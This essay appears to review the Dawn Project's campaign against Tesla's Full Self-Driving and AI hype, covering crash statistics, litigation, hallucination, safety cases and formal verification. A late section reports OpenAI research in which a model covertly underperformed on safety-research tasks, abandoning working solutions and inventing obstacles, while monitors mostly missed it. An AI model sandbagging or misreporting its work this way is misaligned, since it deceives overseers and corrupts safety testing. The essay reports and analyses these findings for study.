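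The most useful recent test was a 1,000-mile evaluation by AMCI Testing, a firm outside O'Dowd's campaign, reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026). The evaluators found that FSD's control of the car had improved dramatically, but that it still made frequent errors in choosing routes and lanes. They also found that drivers relaxed in good conditions and then missed sudden mistakes.

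### The North Carolina crash

The Austin test recreated a real crash that campaigners and reporters have described inconsistently. On 15 March 2023, a 2022 Model Y hit a 17-year-old student leaving a school bus, according to CBS News' *Feds investigating Tesla that hit student leaving a school bus*. Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests* dated the crash to 2022, and the Santa Barbara Independent implied 2024. Police charged the driver with reckless driving and passing a stopped school bus, according to Drive Tesla's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla Crash With Pedestrian in North Carolina*.

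The crash probably involved Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, rather than FSD. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its Autopilot investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used the crash as an example of a Tesla hitting something straight ahead, a category it kept separate from FSD crashes. So the Austin test showed that FSD had a similar weakness two years later, but it did not reproduce what the car's software did in North Carolina.

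### What the death counts include

In July 2025 the Dawn Project cited 50 deaths and 2,185 crashes. By 30 April 2026 its count was 59 deaths and 3,069 crashes since 2021, and TechFinitive later printed 60 and 3,384. The figures combine FSD with Autopilot and come from reports that companies must send NHTSA when a driver-assistance or driverless system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. TechFinitive's introduction described these deaths as "caused by buggy code". In the interview, O'Dowd more accurately spoke of people who had died "from involvement in" such accidents.

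The difference is large. NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use:

| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla's front hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip with automatic steering on | 145 | 0 |
| The driver had switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
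| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| The evidence was insufficient | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 15 of the 29 fatal crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or there was too little evidence. Only one of the 29 counted as an FSD crash. The number of FSD deaths has presumably grown since 2023, because many more people use the software, but nobody can determine it from the Dawn Project's total. When NHTSA escalated a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, it listed nine crashes and one death.

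Recent cases are no easier to sort. A Model Y turning left killed a teacher in Batavia, and *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the car was using FSD. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported another death. Tesla had confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted the details, so the headline could identify the system only as "Autopilot/FSD".

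A death count is also hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. When a California state senator asked the Dawn Project in March 2026 how Tesla compared with other makers, its witness could say only that Tesla accounted for most deaths involving driver-assistance systems. Part of Tesla's higher count may come from better reporting. Teslas send crash data to the company wirelessly, while most of the rival makers NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes.

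### Tesla's own figures

Tesla reports in *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, that cars using FSD have "equivalent or superior" safety on various measures, including collision rates. These figures are given with the miles driven, which the Dawn Project's totals lack.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA that Tesla compares unlike kinds of crash, sets new cars against the whole US fleet and relies on incomplete data, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). NHTSA had already explained why the data are incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of a crash only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in just 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look several times safer than they are. Because a person supervises FSD,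 even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the driver together.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin come closer to testing the software. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about four by one benchmark and 1.6 by another, so the robotaxis crashed roughly 3.5 to nine times as often. This is unlikely to be chance, but the gap may be inflated because companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report to the police. Tesla also keeps the accounts of these crashes confidential, so outsiders cannot exclude those in which its car was not at fault, a check that could clear the company. O'Dowd told Fortune that Tesla was "terrified" of the public learning how defective its software is.

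### Why he objects to human supervision

Tesla responds to most of this evidence by saying that FSD needs an attentive driver, who is responsible for the car. O'Dowd calls this unfair. He told TechFinitive that the software gets into a crash it cannot avoid and hands over control, leaving the driver one second to work out what to do. A car going 62 miles an hour travels 91 feet in that second. He said Tesla then blames the driver for not having been ready.

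This does happen, but NHTSA's data suggest it is not the usual pattern. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes where a Tesla on Autopilot hit something ahead. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in only eight was it visible for less than two. Yet in 82% of the crashes where investigators could check braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

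NHTSA did not blame the drivers alone. They had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, but those requirements were too weak. The regulator called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. Autopilot also resisted manual steering, then switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Its name led them to expect too much of the system.

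O'Dowd would do better to lead with this evidence than with the last second. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they may get worse at it as FSD improves. A driver who has gone 1,500 miles without trouble may not stay as alert as one who must correct the car every eight minutes.

The defence of Tesla's approach was strongest in 2022. About 60,000 cars had FSD that February, and NHTSA's detailed review, which ran to that August, attributed 15 crashes, two injuries and no deaths to it. If FSD was making errors as often as O'Dowd counted, drivers were catching nearly all of them. Those drivers had also accepted Tesla's terms before they could turn it on, though pedestrians and other drivers had not. But about 400,000 cars had FSD by early 2023, and in the year to August 2023 NHTSA added 60 crashes, one of them fatal.

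### What he wants done

O'Dowd wants Tesla to withdraw FSD from customers and test it with trained professional drivers, as he says Waymo did. Arthur Maltin, the Dawn Project's coordinator, told NewsNation that Tesla should fix the known defects or take the software off the road until it does. In July 2025 the group asked lawmakers to ban FSD until Tesla could prove it safe, which follows O'Dowd's usual rule about the burden of proof.

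Professional drivers would probably be more alert than customers, and they know that they are testing. But they would not fully solve the problem. The Austin robotaxis had a poor record even with trained monitors in some of the cars, as the Dawn Project itself pointed out.

The April 2026 report to Congress made three narrower demands. It asked lawmakers to:

- close the "Level 2 loophole", under which Tesla avoids most of the duties of driverless-car companies by classing FSD as driver assistance;
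- make companies register the roads and conditions in which their software can operate safely;
- require crash reports in real time.

O'Dowd complained in the announcement that the Level 2 label lets Tesla "avoid liability" for deaths. He did not say who should pay, what share each party should pay, or what would have to be proved.

The group's testimony to the California Senate a month earlier also offered no rule for dividing blame for failures. The agenda, the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026), lists the witness as Robert O'Dowd of the Dawn Project, not Dan O'Dowd. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), Robert O'Dowd asked the state to hold any program that controls a vehicle to the disclosure standards for Level 4, the class of cars that need no driver within set conditions. He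 also wanted the law to make companies fix known defects promptly or disable the software, and he objected to companies blaming drivers. Dan O'Dowd and his organisation therefore have a definite position on disclosure and repair, but none on liability beyond the view that Tesla escapes too much of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury used ordinary product law to divide the blame for one crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

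In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Angulo told the California hearing that the car had detected a stop sign and pedestrians but had not stopped, and that Autopilot disengaged a little more than a second before impact. This is close to the handover O'Dowd describes. According to Hawkins's *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*, Tesla argued that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. Both accounts can be true, and the jury's division of responsibility is consistent with that.

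A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argued in a supporting brief that punitive damages are inappropriate when a carmaker followed industry standards and someone else was mainly at fault. The plaintiffs had won under strict liability, which requires proof of a defective product but not of negligence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed its own brief on 9 July 2026 and lists the appeal as pending.

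The verdict concerns 2019 software and is not evidence that FSD is defective. But it weakens O'Dowd's claim that the Level 2 label shields Tesla, since the label did not prevent a $243 million judgment. The case strengthens his demand for crash data. Angulo said the hardest part of the case was getting the car's data. Tesla had told police that the recording was corrupted, and the plaintiffs recovered it only with the help of an anonymous hacker.

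### The 2023 recall and California's rules

Regulators have mostly corrected particular faults and left FSD on the road. In February 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 362,758 cars after NHTSA found that FSD could behave unsafely around intersections. The remedy was a software update, so no car had to go to a garage. O'Dowd called it "woefully inadequate" but also claimed victory, saying Tesla had admitted the flaws his tests found. Hetzner (2023) calls that claim an overstatement in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*. Tesla disputed the findings even as it agreed to the recall, and NHTSA described "specific and rare circumstances", not cars running over children.

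A second recall, in December 2023, covered every Tesla with Autopilot and dealt with its weak monitoring of drivers. It addressed O'Dowd's complaint about supervision more directly than the first recall had.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers about what Autopilot and FSD could do. The finding supports O'Dowd's charge that Tesla sells driver assistance as something more. The department could have suspended Tesla's sales in the state, but Tesla had avoided this by February 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

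The state has also begun to settle who is responsible when a car has no driver to ticket. It completed new regulations for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, and CalMatters transcribed a later hearing about them. Since July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the company that runs it. These notices do not apply to FSD in customers' cars, where the person behind the wheel still gets the ticket.

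## Chatbots, superintelligence and the comparison with alignment research

In 2024 O'Dowd widened his campaign from Tesla to the rest of the AI industry. The Dawn Project bought full-page advertisements in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, and the title of its press release, which GlobeNewswire lists, accused Silicon Valley of peddling "snake oil". The targets were Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn Project calls out Big Tech for selling AI snake oil*. The advertisement complained that Microsoft had poured $13 billion into ChatGPT, yet when someone asked it for the US states whose names end in Y, three of its five answers were wrong. (Only Kentucky and New Jersey qualify.)

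In another passage, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Dawn Project Calls Out Big Tech for AI Snake Oil*, the Dawn Project mocked the excuses that promoters make after each expensive failure, such as "it needs more data". It added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted $7 trillion to build "a super AI". Argophilia reported that the group also asked in its advertisements whether the whole business was "The Magnificent Scam by the Magnificent Seven". The Magnificent Seven is a nickname for seven large technology companies, including Tesla.

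O'Dowd's practical demand was that the US government hold the software in power grids and water systems to the security standards it requires for nuclear systems. He also wanted to keep out AI that hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact. His demand would exclude much more than AI, because the Dawn Project objects to commercial-grade software wherever a failure could hurt someone. O'Dowd admits that this would be expensive. He told TWiT that utilities would have to redo all their software, and that when he raised this with them, they replied that they already met the regulations.

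### What has aged in the advertisements

The states question was weak evidence even in 2024, because a model can fail at spelling and still be good at other things. A language model receives text as tokens, chunks of several letters that each become a single number, so its input doesn't directly include the last letter of a word.

The best models now rarely fail such questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, is much the same kind of test as O'Dowd's. It has 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so the advertisement's portrayal of models as incompetent is badly out of date.

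O'Dowd's complaint about consistency has held up better. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five models averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text.

Even rare errors add up in a machine that acts continuously. A controller that makes one decision a second and gets 99.99% of them right makes eight or nine wrong decisions a day. Most might be harmless, but the engineer has to know which ones aren't. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, reaches a conclusion similar to O'Dowd's. She expects AI weapons to have the reliability problems of self-driving cars and calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because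 its output varies unpredictably and it cannot reliably check itself.

### Is hallucination unsolvable?

O'Dowd said AI researchers accept that hallucinations are a "fundamental and unsolvable weakness" of language models. Some do, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The paper attributes much of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and developers end up selecting models that guess.

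Their remedy is to set a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model does best by staying silent unless it is at least 75% sure.

OpenAI reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, though *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that performance remained uneven across tasks. It would have been fair to call the problem "unsolved", but "unsolvable" goes too far. The remedy of declining to answer, however, suits chatbots better than O'Dowd's power stations. A chatbot can decline with little harm, but when a grid controller declines to act, something else must take over, and engineers must verify that fallback.

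### Extermination as a sales pitch

The Dawn Project treated talk of human extinction as part of the sales pitch for AI. On its website, it said AI developers were promising a paradise in which nobody has to work, "or maybe it will exterminate everyone", and called them "modern-day itinerant preachers selling patent medicine". Its reasoning seems to be that anyone who warns that a product could end the world is also advertising its power.

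Another safety engineer, Heidy Khlaaf, has been just as dismissive. Angwin (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, quoted Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, calling such theories "a distraction tactic".

The sales-pitch reading now looks wrong as an account of what people inside the companies believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to help them sell their products. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed that the belief was sincere, according to Fortune (2026). Sincere people can be mistaken, and a company can profit from a fear its staff really hold. But profiting from a warning doesn't make it wrong,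 and the same is true of O'Dowd, who sells the remedy for the dangers he warns of.

O'Dowd does not appear to have discussed superintelligence or extinction since. When TWiT's hosts asked him in August 2026 how AI had changed the threats he deals with, he talked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws. He played it down, saying that people had reported 48,000 vulnerabilities to the national database in a year, compared with perhaps 20 to 50 from Mythos.

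That comparison probably understates what Mythos can do. Demeo (2026) explains in *Mythos Is the AI the Grid Should Fear* that Anthropic gave about 50 vetted organisations access so they could find and patch flaws before attackers used them. A public database is a poor measure of this private work. O'Dowd made a better point when he said that Mythos finds flaws that programmers have already put in software, so the lasting fix is to stop building critical systems from flawed code.

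### Where O'Dowd and alignment researchers differ

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. O'Dowd has not discussed it, so any comparison has to start from what his standard implies.

O'Dowd and many alignment researchers both want developers to bear the burden of proof, and both distrust systems whose workings nobody can understand. But O'Dowd worries about defective software in control of something deadly, such as a car that doesn't stop for a school bus. Alignment researchers worry about defects too, but also about a capable system that pursues the wrong aim or behaves well only when it is being tested. Greater capability makes O'Dowd's car safer, but it makes that kind of system more dangerous.

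O'Dowd and alignment researchers would also draw the boundary of regulation in different places. Engineers classify software as safety-critical by the job it is given, and O'Dowd wants to keep AI out of those jobs. An AI coding assistant has no such job, so under his rule it could be released with little scrutiny. But a sufficiently capable assistant with network access might break into a power station that nobody had connected it to. To cover that risk, regulators would have to classify AI systems by their capabilities as well as their intended use.

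O'Dowd's infrastructure programme would still help, since a grid that can withstand foreign hackers is also harder for an AI system to attack. A commentator in UnHerd (2026) wants governments to concentrate on protecting infrastructure and give up "futile attempts" to prevent self-improving AI. But governments could do both, and a secure grid would not stop an AI system that worked by deceiving people.

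### What a defect standard would catch

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) provides a test case. Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

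Astra's behaviour would breach a requirement to "do the assigned work, or say openly that you have not", so O'Dowd could call it a defect like any other. Finding the defect is harder, because a tester who ran only the safety version would have recorded a 10% success rate and concluded that the tasks were difficult. The gap in success rates shows up only when someone changes the stated purpose and keeps everything else the same. Software engineers already use this method, called metamorphic testing, but they have to guess which change to try.

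Conventional software can also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) then identified the responsible code in the engine software. Tracing code to requirements, as aviation developers must, should expose such code, but the method doesn't work on a neural network. OpenAI saw the gap grow during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but did not find the exact cause. Its automatic monitors also mostly missed the behaviour.

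This kind of failure also undermines statistical testing, which assumes that trials resemble real use. If a system can tell when it is being tested, even a million trials without a failure may be no guide to how it will behave in real use.

OpenAI associated the drop with Astra's ethical doubts, so the result doesn't show that the model was hiding from tests. The company said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so people can disagree about whether the model had the wrong aim. The concealment is easier to condemn, and a requirement to report honestly would cover it.

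### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety engineers and alignment researchers have found common ground in the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a given system is safe for a given use. Nuclear and railway engineers have long written them. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI and described four arguments a developer might make:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe;
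- outside controls would prevent one;
- the system could cause one but can be trusted not to;
- credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Developers can support the first argument by using ordinary tests to show that a model fails at dangerous tasks. But the Astra result is a reason for caution about this evidence, because such tests will understate the abilities of a model that does less than it can without anyone noticing.

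Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent their careers on the assurance of critical systems, criticised the AI companies' approach in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They think developers define the system too narrowly, for example by examining a model without the tools and people around it. They also think developers say too little about how much risk is tolerable and lack theories that would justify predicting a model's behaviour from its test results. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software does, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the methods used for everyday software can be extended to provide it.

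Most of that matches O'Dowd's view. But in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), the same pair accept that nobody can thoroughly understand a neural network and still don't ask for a ban. They propose surrounding the network with simpler guards that engineers can verify, though they admit that these guards often need AI themselves to perceive their environment, as in self-driving cars.

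### Mathematical guarantees and the specification problem

Some AI researchers have asked for more than O'Dowd does. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable superhuman AI. In their scheme, an AI system writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. A small checking program, simple enough for people to trust, verifies the proof, so they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the program. The hardware runs only programs with a verified proof.

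*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader version with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

The specification is where this gets difficult. Take the rule "never hit a pedestrian". A car's camera supplies millions of numbers for brightness and colour, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers can prove a weaker property, that a network gives the same answer for every image x close to a particular photograph x₀:

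if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x₀).

This protects against tiny changes to one photograph, but it doesn't cover a child in a costume who looks unlike any photograph in the set.

Even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, "never hit a pedestrian" would be an incomplete specification. A car that never moves satisfies the rule, so the specification must also require the car to get somewhere. But someone can step out too close to a moving car for it to stop in time, so the rule has to change to something like "never hit a pedestrian who behaves reasonably", which requires a definition of "reasonably".

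Engineers can prove useful things when they choose a narrower rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated how far a car must stay behind another to be able to stop in time:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate before reacting, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the answer is about 58 metres. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the rear car has measured the gap and the front car's speed correctly, which in practice may depend on a neural network.

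"Do no harm" is harder still, because an AI system that gives medical advice will harm some patients through side effects and others by withholding treatment, and people disagree about which harms are acceptable. To predict all of these harms, a world model would have to cover human biology and much of society. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an AI system without goals of its own that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This is more practical, but it provides an estimate instead of a guarantee, and people must still decide what counts as harm.

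### AI-written proofs and the cost of verified software

Formal verification works much better for conventional programs, where its main drawback has been the labor it requires. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Klein and colleagues described in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that the code meets its specification took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work.

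Kleppmann expects AI to do most of this work, and says hallucination matters little here because the checking program rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), a group that included Tegmark, tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. On a separate set of Dafny proofs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have since improved a great deal and now write machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics.

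AI is therefore making proofs easier to produce, at least for small programs whose specification someone has already written. There is much less evidence about how much effort it would take to verify a whole operating system this way. Someone must also check that the specification is complete enough. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. To rule out the race conditions that worry O'Dowd, the specification would also have to cover timing.

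O'Dowd objects that AI is too erratic to write critical code. This is a good reason to reject unchecked AI code, but a much weaker reason to reject code that comes with a machine-checked proof. The finished program also does not have to contain a neural network, so his engineers could read it line by line as they do now.
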